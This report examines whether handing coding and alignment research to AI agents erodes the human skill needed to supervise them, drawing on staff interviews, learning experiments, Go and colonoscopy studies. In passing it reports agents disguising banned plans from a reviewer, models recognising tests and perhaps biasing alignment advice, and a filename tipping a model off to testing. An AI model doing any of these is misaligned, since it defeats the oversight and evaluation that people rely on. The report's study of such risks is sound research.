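In the interviews, some staff worried about their skills "atrophying" as they delegated more. Anthropic calls the underlying problem the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, supervising it requires coding skill, and coding skill may fade in people who leave the coding to Claude. Bainbridge described the same problem in plant operators, who lost the skills they needed to take over in an emergency. People supervising Claude need their skills for every piece of work they approve, so losing them can cause trouble even without an emergency.

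One employee worried much less about being unable to do the tasks alone than about being unable to use AI safely on tasks that matter. In alignment research terms, this person could accept losing hands-on skill if they kept evaluative skill, but feared losing both together. A security engineer gave an example of this evaluative skill. Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior colleague would suggest, and it took experience to see the danger.

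Staff also described how the learning gets lost. An engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of irrelevant documentation and code, but learns how the whole system works in the process. Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer learns much less about the system. Another employee used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall them later when talking with colleagues, but now asks AI how to use the tool and has to ask again next time.

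A third pointed out that people learn a task by solving an easy case and then struggling with a harder one, and that Claude can do the easy case for them. If alignment research is delegated in stages, AI gets the easy tasks first, so someone who joins the field late in the process might meet her first hard problem without ever having solved an easy one.

Experienced engineers risk losing skills they already have, while beginners risk never acquiring them. One senior engineer used AI mainly where the right answer was already familiar, having learned to recognise it by doing software engineering "the hard way". The same engineer thought that a beginner would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep growing and not simply accept what the model produced. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, programmers who used AI while learning a new software library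 understood it less well than those who did not.

Colleagues used to be another source of incidental learning. About half of those interviewed said that collaboration had not changed, but one employee now sends 80 to 90% of questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but conceded that they got better answers and learned faster. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*, reports one response from Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Claude Code. She said that her team had started lunches where people program in pairs, and that she learned something every time she watched someone work. According to an Anthropic spokesperson, pairs once worked through a tough problem together and now increasingly watch how the other person uses AI. That probably makes people better at running agents,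 but it is less clear that it makes them better at catching an agent's mistakes.

### Practise, relearn or let go

Staff who agreed that they were writing less code disagreed about what to do. One Anthropic engineer occasionally solves a problem by hand that Claude could handle, to stay sharp. This resembles Bainbridge's advice that operators control the plant manually for part of each shift, but it was a personal habit, and the study has no evidence on how much practice would be enough.

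Others saw little problem. One said that working with AI still required careful thinking and had helped them learn faster, because they could test ideas more quickly. Another reported losing only minor skills, such as making charts, and said they could still write critical code "very well". Both may be right, but their accounts rest only on their own judgment.

A more pragmatic engineer admitted to atrophying "for sure" but said that the skills could come back if they were ever needed. But when an accounting firm switched off one of its automated systems, its staff had trouble taking the work back. A programmer who can no longer write a program finds out as soon as she tries, whereas a reviewer who can no longer see a certain kind of flaw approves the work without noticing it, so she has no signal that it is time to relearn.

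One answer was that talk of "getting rusty" assumes coding will one day go back to what it was before the Claude models of 2024, but that it won't. That forecast looks right so far, but it doesn't resolve the paradox of supervision. Even if no one has to write code by hand again, someone must still decide whether the code is right.

### A survey without a test

Anthropic mostly reports that "some" staff held these views, so it is unknown how common each one was. It is also unclear whom the 132 people represent. Of them, 68 answered an open call on internal chat channels and 64 replied to direct messages sent to 207 colleagues, a response rate of 31%. Anthropic then interviewed the first 53 who responded. It warns that people with strong opinions about Claude, positive or negative, were probably more likely to answer.

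The first item on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name, so the answers were not anonymous. Anthropic suspects that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. If they did, their admissions of fading skill would be more credible, because those admissions make neither Claude nor the speaker look good. On the other hand, Anthropic advertises its concern about AI risk, so staff may feel welcome to voice worries about supervision.

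Staff estimated how much they used Claude, and how much they could delegate to it, by choosing ranges 20 percentage points wide, so an average such as 59% looks more precise than the answers behind it. The lowest range covered both people who could delegate nothing and people who could delegate a fifth of their work. People are also poor judges of how AI affects their work. Anthropic cites an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. METR (2026) later reviewed a different Anthropic staff survey, on use of the company's models, and found it weak evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

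The largest gap is that Anthropic did not test anyone. The form has questions on time, output and delegation but none on skill, and nobody had to find a bug without help. The study shows that some capable people believe they are losing skills, and it gives a plausible account of how, but it cannot show that they are losing them, let alone that their reviews have got worse. Anthropic could begin to fill the gap with an annual exercise in which volunteers review a set of code changes, some with seeded errors, without using AI. It could then compare their scores with how much each person delegates. The form already has a question on years of experience, so the company could look at newcomers separately.

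### From writing code to approving it

The staff in the study used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, both now well over a year old. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Greg Brockman has put the figure for OpenAI at 80%. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One employee had personally written no code for about five months.

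The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure its share of the decisions, since a person can specify every detail of a program that Claude types. A newer measure comes closer to showing who directs the work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings made by its own models. Under the definition quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, and the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". They point out that this doesn't require the human to understand the work. An engineer who reads every line and one who glances at a summary would both count as supervisors.

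Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and it says the quality is already roughly equal. If people cannot review as fast as Claude writes, Anthropic expects that "human review will become the bottleneck". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes review as already the constraint inside the company.

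A company with this bottleneck can slow the work down, have people review each change less thoroughly, or give some of the reviewing to AI. Anthropic has added an automated checker, a version of Claude that reads proposed changes before they merge. When Anthropic ran it over past changes, it found that the checker would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its public website. That result is useful, but it covers only bugs that people had missed, so it can't show whether people or the checker are better reviewers overall. The checker would also have missed about two thirds of those bugs.

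Code review shows signs of strain in open-source AI projects, where outsiders can see the reviews. Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on changes with traces of AI use as they had on changes in early 2024. Regular contributors were submitting far more code by then, so reviewers may have been doing as much reviewing as before, but over more code.

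The companies publish how often people intervene in agents' work, but these figures are a poor guide to how well staff understand that work. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded, and a session counts as a success only if the user did not need to correct the agent. If staff became worse at noticing mistakes, they would make fewer corrections, and the success rate would rise unless the judging model caught what they had missed.

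For now, Anthropic sees judgement as the human advantage, including which problems to choose, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Its main example from alignment research fits this, since people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. In April 2026 its agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had taken a week to close 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

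Judgement may not remain an exclusively human skill. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments where the human had done badly and a Claude model did the judging. The rise over time is harder to dismiss, but if staff relied on it, they would be trusting one Claude model's assessment of another.

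Companies chose to release these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the aim of an automated researcher working "under human supervision", but the metrics OpenAI and Anthropic publish do not measure whether the supervisors understand the work they supervise.

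### Public statements from inside the companies

Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, gives a stronger warning than most of Anthropic's interviewees. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (Selsam, 2026), he says people are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, he adds that researchers and engineers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world", and that he barely looks at raw code any more.

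Selsam names two losses that need different remedies. Training can restore ability, but it does little for a capable researcher who no longer feels that the work is hers. The remark about perception is more worrying for evaluative skill, because a researcher who learns what happened in an experiment from a model's summary may reason well about the summary and still have no independent view of the experiment.

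Selsam makes this point in passing. His main argument is that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so they will seem aligned whether or not they are. He also suspects that models may soon bias the advice they give on alignment, if they have not already begun to. That bias would appear just as people became less able to notice it. Selsam offers no data on his colleagues, and he wrote to raise an alarm. But he is describing his own habits, and he does not exaggerate what models can do. He says that designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments still holds research back, and that there is no clear trend in this area to extrapolate.

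Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, gives a similar account. Bodkin and colleagues quote him saying that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, to read another's output, and that people were still reading the code about one model generation ago. Bowkis and colleagues warned that copies of a model may make the same mistakes, so a second copy is a weaker check than a second person.

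Addy Osmani, an engineer at Anthropic, describes how careful people stop checking AI's work. In TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'*, he says that nothing in his working day now forces him to think critically. A person reads one answer carefully and finds it good, skims the next, scans only the outline of the one after, and eventually cannot explain a line of the work even with the agent's help. At first this is automation bias, because the person still has the skill but has stopped paying attention. Osmani expects the skill to go too, "probably faster than you might guess". He does not want people to give up agents, but he advises them to practise core skills, form an idea before asking AI, and make sure they understand the decisions it has made, because a human remains responsible for the result.

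An unnamed employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* feels superfluous on days when everything works. On days when everything breaks, the employee says, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This person may be as skilled as ever but have lost track of what the agents were doing.

### Is an AI agent like a compiler?

The history of programming offers the best reason to be calm about losing skills to AI. Early programmers entered instructions by flipping switches. Later they wrote assembly language, which stays close to the machine's instructions, and managed the computer's memory by hand. Modern languages took over those chores, programmers turned to larger questions, and few people would now call a web developer incompetent for being unable to write assembly. Anthropic suggests that English may be the next programming language, and one of its staff advises aspiring engineers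 to learn high-level concepts and get good at having AI write the code. Another is glad to have learned how to build a linked list, a basic way of storing data that modern languages handle automatically, but no longer thinks the skill is important.

One engineer in the study noted that most programmers lost a deep understanding of how memory works after the earlier change. Software development survived that loss because programmers can rely on the compiler, the program that translates high-level code into machine instructions. The rules of the programming language fix what each line must do, and the compiler has to produce instructions that do it, so a programmer who understands her own code knows what the program will do without reading the machine instructions. Compilers have bugs, but many people use the same compiler, and once someone finds a bug, a single repair fixes it for everyone.

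A request in English specifies far less than source code does. If a researcher asks an agent to test whether a new training method makes a model more honest, the agent has to choose the questions, the number of runs, the settings, and how to treat answers that are not clearly honest or dishonest. The request specifies none of these choices, any of them can change the result, and another run of the same agent might choose differently. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a file named "scheming_test.py". The name would not affect what a compiled program does, but in a safety experiment it could reveal to the model that it is being tested and make the result worthless. A researcher who worked only in English would never see the name. Compilers also have no incentive to mislead programmers, whereas some of Chen and colleagues' agents tried to disguise banned plans from a reviewer.

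The comparison works much better where people can say exactly what they want and test for it. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speedup, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. If the checks are thorough, nobody has to read the new code to trust it, because the checks do the job that a language's rules do for a compiler. Much engineering and some alignment research can be specified and tested this way. For the rest, the abstraction argument depends on a precise specification that nobody has written.

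Anthropic also mentions the step from individual contributor to manager, which is probably the closer comparison. Managers give loosely worded instructions and accept work they have not inspected line by line. But many managers did the job themselves before they supervised it, like the former manual operators who ran the automated plants Bainbridge described, whereas the next generation of research supervisors may never have done the research themselves.

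Some specialists kept the older skills as programming became more abstract. They still write compilers and work close to the machine, and everyone else relies on them. Alignment research could try the same arrangement, with most people directing agents in English while a minority keep running experiments by hand and check samples of the agents' work. The field is so small that this minority might number a few dozen. Someone would have to choose them and let them work slowly while their colleagues' output multiplied.

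## Experiments on learning with AI

Even a few dozen specialists who ran experiments by hand would eventually need successors, who would have to learn the work when agents can do most of it. Experienced people can lose a skill by relying on a tool, as endoscopists in Poland seem to have done according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). Newcomers may never develop the skill at all. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI could only give opinions about this, but several research groups have measured it by having some people learn with AI and others without, then testing everyone with the tool switched off.

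### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied whether programmers who use AI on an unfamiliar task still learn the skills they would need to supervise AI-written code. They chose Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that handle several jobs at once, such as fetching one record while waiting for another. Few people know Trio, and it involves ideas beyond ordinary Python.

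The researchers recruited 52 people through a crowd-work platform and paid them $150 each. All had used Python for more than a year and wrote it at least weekly, and none had used Trio. Anthropic, which ran the fellowship programme behind the study, describes them as mostly junior, but 29 had at least seven years of coding experience. Most were experienced programmers learning an unfamiliar library, much like an engineer who moves into alignment research.

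After a short warm-up without AI, each person had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs. One printed a line every second while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half the participants a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete correct solution on request. The other half had the same instructions and web search but no assistant. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible and to expect a quiz afterward.

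Participants took the quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points, on the ideas behind the two programs, and it covered concepts, reading code, and debugging. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because syntax errors are easy to fix with a web search or an AI query.

Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI 67%. The paper gives the gap as 17% but also as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%. The gap is roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who worked without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. Because each group had only 26 people, the data are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

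The AI users finished in about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for those without AI, a difference that chance could easily produce. The group without AI learned more even though four of its members ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished both.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, and they show the result only in a chart, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Their explanation is plausible. The typical person without AI hit three errors during the task, and the typical AI user hit one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself, such as calling a function and never waiting for its result. People had to understand the idea behind such an error to get past it, and the quiz tested the same ideas.

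Debugging is the skill in these experiments closest to evaluating research, since both involve noticing that plausible work is wrong and saying why. But people answering a debugging question know to look for a fault, while a reviewer of research has to suspect one first. Faulty code also tends to produce an error message or a visibly wrong output, whereas a flawed analysis can produce a chart that looks fine.

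### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had asked the assistant to do.

| What the person did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions until it made sense | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
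| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The first three rows average about 69% and the last three about 33%, weighted by the number of people in each row. The twelve people who used AI to understand the task did about as well as the group with no AI, so the AI group's shortfall seems to come entirely from the other twelve.

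That reading could be wrong, because people chose how to use the assistant, and their choices may reflect ability or interest. The twelve who asked good questions may have been stronger programmers who would have scored 80% without AI, in which case the assistant lowered their scores too. Random assignment establishes the average loss but not how much each kind of user lost. Anthropic also says that the analysis does not show a causal link between a way of using AI and a score.

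The four slowest people also scored lowest. They repeatedly asked the assistant to check or repair the code, much as some OpenAI staff have one copy of a model read another's output. Four people are too few to prove anything about this habit, but the result doesn't support the idea that newcomers learn to judge work by having AI judge it for them.

Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the score. Training newcomers by having them copy out an agent's code would probably teach them very little.

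The AI users seem to have known that they were missing something. People without AI rated their own learning higher, and some AI users wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But people find it hard not to use AI. In the study's first pilot, 35% of those asked to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to move to another platform and record people's screens.

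### What an hour with one library can show

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when they hand it to AI, and thinks this was obvious, but he objects to what readers conclude from it. He points out that the assistant in the experiment ran on a model that was already old, and that about half the AI users spent time retyping its code. By his reading, those who did not were 25% faster. He also argues that someone who learns less from each task may learn more overall by doing more tasks. In his example, AI users learn 75% as much per task, so they learn the same amount overall if they complete a third more tasks.

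A one-hour experiment with one library cannot settle this. Goedecke himself suspects that nothing replaces working painstakingly through a codebase, and he expects the faster engineer to gain breadth but lose some depth. That may be a bad trade for a reviewer of safety research, because the objections that sank the two agent-written papers in Kirgis and colleagues' trial came largely from depth of knowledge.

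Goedecke also points out that software engineers are paid to deliver working code, not to learn. This is true of most engineers, so the result may matter little to most software firms. But an organisation that will need people to judge safety evidence in 2029 is also paying for its junior staff to learn.

Shen and Tamkin count their study's short duration as a limitation, since skills form over months or years. They expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents leave a person even less to do, but have not tested this. A stronger model would also make fewer mistakes, so people who relied on it would encounter fewer of the errors that seem to have taught the other group.

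### Nearly a thousand pupils in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a much larger experiment, in which nearly 1,000 high-school pupils reviewed mathematics in class and worked through practice problems. One group had a chatbot that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. A second had a chatbot that used the same model, GPT-4, but with teachers' input and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The third group had no AI.

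During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot earned grades 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the guided tutor earned grades 127% higher. Then Bastani and colleagues took the tools away and set an exam. Pupils who had used the plain chatbot did 17% worse than pupils who had never had AI. Those who had used the guided tutor did about as well as the group without AI. (The 17% is relative to the other pupils' grades. Shen and Tamkin's 17 is a difference in percentage points, and in relative terms the gap they found is about 25%.)

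Pupils using the plain chatbot often just asked it for the answer, according to KQED, a public broadcaster. They did much better than the textbook group in practice sessions but worse on the exam. An employer who judges junior researchers by what they produce with agents is in the same position as a teacher who saw only the practice sessions.

*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that students who used the guided tutor did not score higher on the exam, so the experiment shows only that a tutor that withholds answers can avoid most of the harm. The same paper cites a more positive result from a randomised study of undergraduate physics, in which Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more in the short run from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active class sessions.

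*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) is an observational study of records from ALEKS, a commercial platform for learning mathematics. It concludes that generative AI has reduced how long pupils study and how much they learn. According to the education website FutureEd, the changes appeared only in problems that pupils can easily pass to AI, disappeared under supervision, and grew steadily over nearly three years. The link to AI is an inference from this pattern. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and four of its authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

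### Students and support workers who gained

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with a similar design. Undergraduates in a supervised room studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, some with ordinary AI tools and some without. They then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Access to AI raised scores on the first test, and a smaller gain remained after a week. The gain lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had let it write for them.

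Contractor and Reyes attribute the gain partly to how students used their time. Students with AI spent less of the session writing and more of it reading and looking things up, and they also enjoyed the work more. This may explain why the two experiments had different results. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI took over the writing while the tests covered the topic, so students had more time to learn what would be tested. In the Trio experiment, AI took over the part of the task that would have taught people the answers to the quiz.

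Workers can also learn on the job. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a firm that had introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live conversations. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by more among newer and less skilled staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the assistant went down, workers who had been using it kept some of their gains. Less experienced workers had also started to communicate more like their strongest colleagues.

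This was one kind of work in one firm, and Tsipursky notes that outages are weaker evidence than a long randomised trial. In other workplaces, the gains have disappeared when the tool was removed. For example, Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data-science tasks with AI but not after they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants had not got worse, but they had learned little while performing well with AI.

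### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat a world champion at the board game Go, and strong programs became widely available over the following year. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They had KataGo, a program far stronger than any person, simulate 10,000 game patterns for each move. They measured decision quality by comparing the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. This measure barely changed over the first 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

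To check whether players had only memorised the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory could not help. The roughly 60% of professionals' moves that differed from KataGo's choice had improved. Moves 21 to 50 had improved, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any sequence in the record. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line.

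Players had also become better at trying new things. Shin and colleagues fitted this equation to the whole set of moves, with adjustments for the player and the stage of the game:

quality = 0.60 × after − 0.61 × novel + 0.52 × (after × novel)

Here "after" is 1 for moves made since superhuman programs appeared and 0 for earlier ones, and "novel" is 1 for the first move in a game that departs from all recorded play. Familiar moves gained 0.60 on the index, and novel moves gained about 1.1 (0.60 + 0.52). Novel moves scored 0.61 below familiar ones before the programs appeared and about 0.09 below them afterward.

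Professionals may also have improved for reasons unrelated to the software, such as a surge of interest in the game. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes this explanation less likely. Go players in the Korean Army who had no access to a strong program did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones, which is encouraging if the worry is about newcomers.

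However, the programs' lead over people is much larger than the improvement people have made. No human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Under the standard Elo formula, the weaker player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)), so the best human would be expected to win about one game in 1,600. Someone who studies with such a program becomes a better player but would still rarely be able to tell when the program has made a mistake. Alignment researchers could improve in the same way and still lack the skill to review the newest systems.

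### Why some people learned and others did not

| Study | What the AI supplied | Test without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Explanations or finished code, as the user chose | Concepts, code reading and debugging, straight afterwards | Worse than without AI |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Answers on request | Mathematics exam | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Hints | Mathematics exam | About the same |
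| Contractor and Reyes | Explanations or finished text, as the user chose | Knowledge of the topic, at once and a week later | Better |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies | Issues resolved per hour during outages | Some gains kept |
| Shin and colleagues | Preferred moves and chances of winning | Quality of moves in professional games | Better than before the programs |

Whether the AI gives answers or reasons explains part of this. The clearest evidence comes from Bastani and colleagues, who randomly assigned pupils to two versions of the same model and found that the version that held back answers did no harm. But people also learned from Go programs, which show the best move and the odds of winning without explaining the move in words, and from the customer-support assistant, which offered finished replies.

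Those two groups both had reason to act on their own judgement soon afterwards, and could find out how it went. Go players use the programs to review their games, then play the next one alone. Tsipursky suggests something similar for support work, where a person revises a suggested reply, sees how the customer reacts and takes the next case. He calls this a hypothesis, since no study has randomly varied the feedback. It also fits the Trio result, where the AI users got little of the instant feedback that a failing program gives, because the assistant's code usually worked the first time.

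Feedback has to be accurate as well as quick. A Go program's evaluation of a move is close to correct because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner. A customer's reaction is less reliable, since customers can be satisfied with wrong advice.

The tests also measured different things. Issues resolved per hour measures speed and fluency, not whether a support worker would notice a bad suggestion. Of the studies in the table, only Shen and Tamkin's included questions about finding faults. Tsipursky describes a related experiment in which researchers gave 758 knowledge workers realistic consulting tasks. AI helped with 18 of the tasks. On another problem, chosen because it was beyond the AI's abilities, people with AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer than people without it. This looks like automation bias and isn't evidence of lost skill, but reviewers of AI-produced research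 are there to handle such cases.

### A junior researcher with an agent

Suppose a first-year researcher has to find out whether a training method makes a model less sycophantic. She can give the whole question to an agent and receive working code, results and a summary. This matches the fourth row of Shen and Tamkin's table, and the agent will have dealt with the failures for her. She can also decide first what evidence would convince her, write down what she expects, do part of the analysis by hand and question the agent about the rest. She would then finish later, and her manager would see less output that month.

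She has trouble getting feedback. Faulty code may fail within minutes, but when she misreads a result, she has no customer or opponent to show her the mistake.

For measurable problems, somebody could build a newcomer an equivalent of the Go program KataGo. If Chen and colleagues shared the records of their agents' roughly 1,600 attempts, she could read an agent's explanation of its method, predict the score and check it, dozens of times in a week. She would probably develop a good sense of which training methods work. She would not learn whether the benchmark measured the right thing, because she would be checking her predictions against the benchmark itself. To learn that, she would need a senior researcher's opinion, which is slower to get and less reliable than KataGo's evaluations.

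Newcomers might not follow a rule against using AI on their first projects. People in Shen and Tamkin's pilots broke a no-AI rule even after warnings. A junior researcher has better reasons to learn than a crowd worker paid a flat fee, but she also has deadlines and colleagues who move faster. If the pattern in the ALEKS data is what it appears to be, supervised sessions would work better than trusting newcomers to follow the rule.

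*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use show people applying the skill they already have far more readily than they show whether the next generation is forming any. It calls this a stock–formation gap. Controlled studies can observe skill forming, but only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning widely. An AI company could easily miss the problem among its junior researchers, because the number of experiments per researcher would rise whether or not they were learning from them.

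### Where later judges would come from

Africa's advice to stop funding implementation capacity rests on a forecast from March 2026. He expected AI to automate well-specified technical work almost fully within 6 to 12 months, and expected research taste and judgement about alignment to stay mostly human for at least 18 months. As execution gets easier, each good decision about what to study affects more work, so he would put the money into senior researchers with good taste. He would also keep funding open-ended technical work, such as designing a new kind of test for a model, and work that turns vague worries into precise questions. Newcomers would therefore still have places to learn, though they would start on harder problems than their predecessors did.

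People probably can't start there. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge that laboratory scientists rarely write down. An experienced researcher can recognise a result that "looks too clean" without being able to say fully how. Published papers also leave out most of what failed. The paper gives this as a reason why AI trained on papers lacks such knowledge, but a newcomer who learns mainly by reading has the same gap. Running into errors and working through them seems to be what helped the people without AI in the Trio experiment. Agents could help in one respect, because their logs keep the failed attempts that papers omit, and a newcomer with time could read them.

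In *Position*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) recount how a specialist in complexity theory used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem. The specialist noticed that the draft left out relevant earlier work and that one step of the proof relied on a false assumption. They liken the arrangement to an expert working with a junior collaborator, and think that without the specialist's expertise it would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper. They also warn that relying too much on AI may deskill junior researchers in particular. Today's senior researchers gain a fast assistant, but it takes the junior role in which many of them learned. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher whom Lenharo interviewed, expects the same deskilling in accounting and law as AI takes over the basic tasks of people early in their careers.

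How much this matters for alignment research depends on how long the field will need human judges. Africa mentions one person's view that people may not have better ideas than AI by the end of 2026, and calls that view highly speculative. If something like that happened, training new judges would be a waste. If people still have to rule on safety evidence in the 2030s, a field that had hired only senior researchers would have to rely on those who remained.

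The field is young enough for the problem to be fixable. Chen and colleagues' experienced recruits averaged only 2.5 years in AI safety, so training their replacements might take a few years of good practice rather than decades. That practice would look expensive, because at the rates Chen and colleagues paid, an hour of a researcher's time costs as much as about 37 hours of an agent's, and the agent would often do the implementation better. A grant for such work makes sense only as payment for training. Goedecke similarly compares engineers to doctors, who spend a lot of time in classes because the job doesn't teach them everything, and he imagines engineers spending 20% of their time studying their own codebases by hand. A funder unsure whether the training was worth the money could award some of these grants by lottery and later test how well winners and losers catch seeded errors.

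## Endoscopists in Poland after AI was introduced

Most of the learning experiments tested newcomers, or experienced people doing something new to them. Alignment research also needs its experienced reviewers to keep their judgement. The most direct evidence on keeping such skills comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cites only one study with direct evidence that clinicians may get worse at working without AI once they are used to it. That study examined Polish doctors looking for early signs of bowel cancer.

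### Finding growths before they become cancer

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera into the large bowel, then inspects the lining on a screen while drawing the tube back out. The main targets are adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer if left in place. Some are only a few millimetres across and some sit behind a fold, so the doctor has to bring the whole lining into view and recognise a growth when it appears.

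The AI tool helps only with recognition. It analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth, and the doctor decides whether it is one. The tool can't mark a growth that the camera doesn't show.

The usual measure of how well a doctor finds adenomas is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Nobody can count the adenomas a doctor missed, but if two doctors see similar patients, and one finds adenomas in 30% of them and the other in 20%, the second is probably missing some. Higher rates are also associated with a lower risk of later cancer. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points while it was switched on.

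### Before and after at four centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how doctors who had been using an AI tool performed without it. Four Polish centres in the ACCEPT trial installed the tool between 25 November and 14 December 2021. After that, it switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers used past records to compare diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI during roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after it arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

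Nineteen endoscopists did the procedures. Each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Before the AI tool was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 22.4% of 648. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex, and alarm symptoms, and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

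The rate fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. The later figures for each centre are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Centre | Before the tool arrived | Afterwards, on days without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) |
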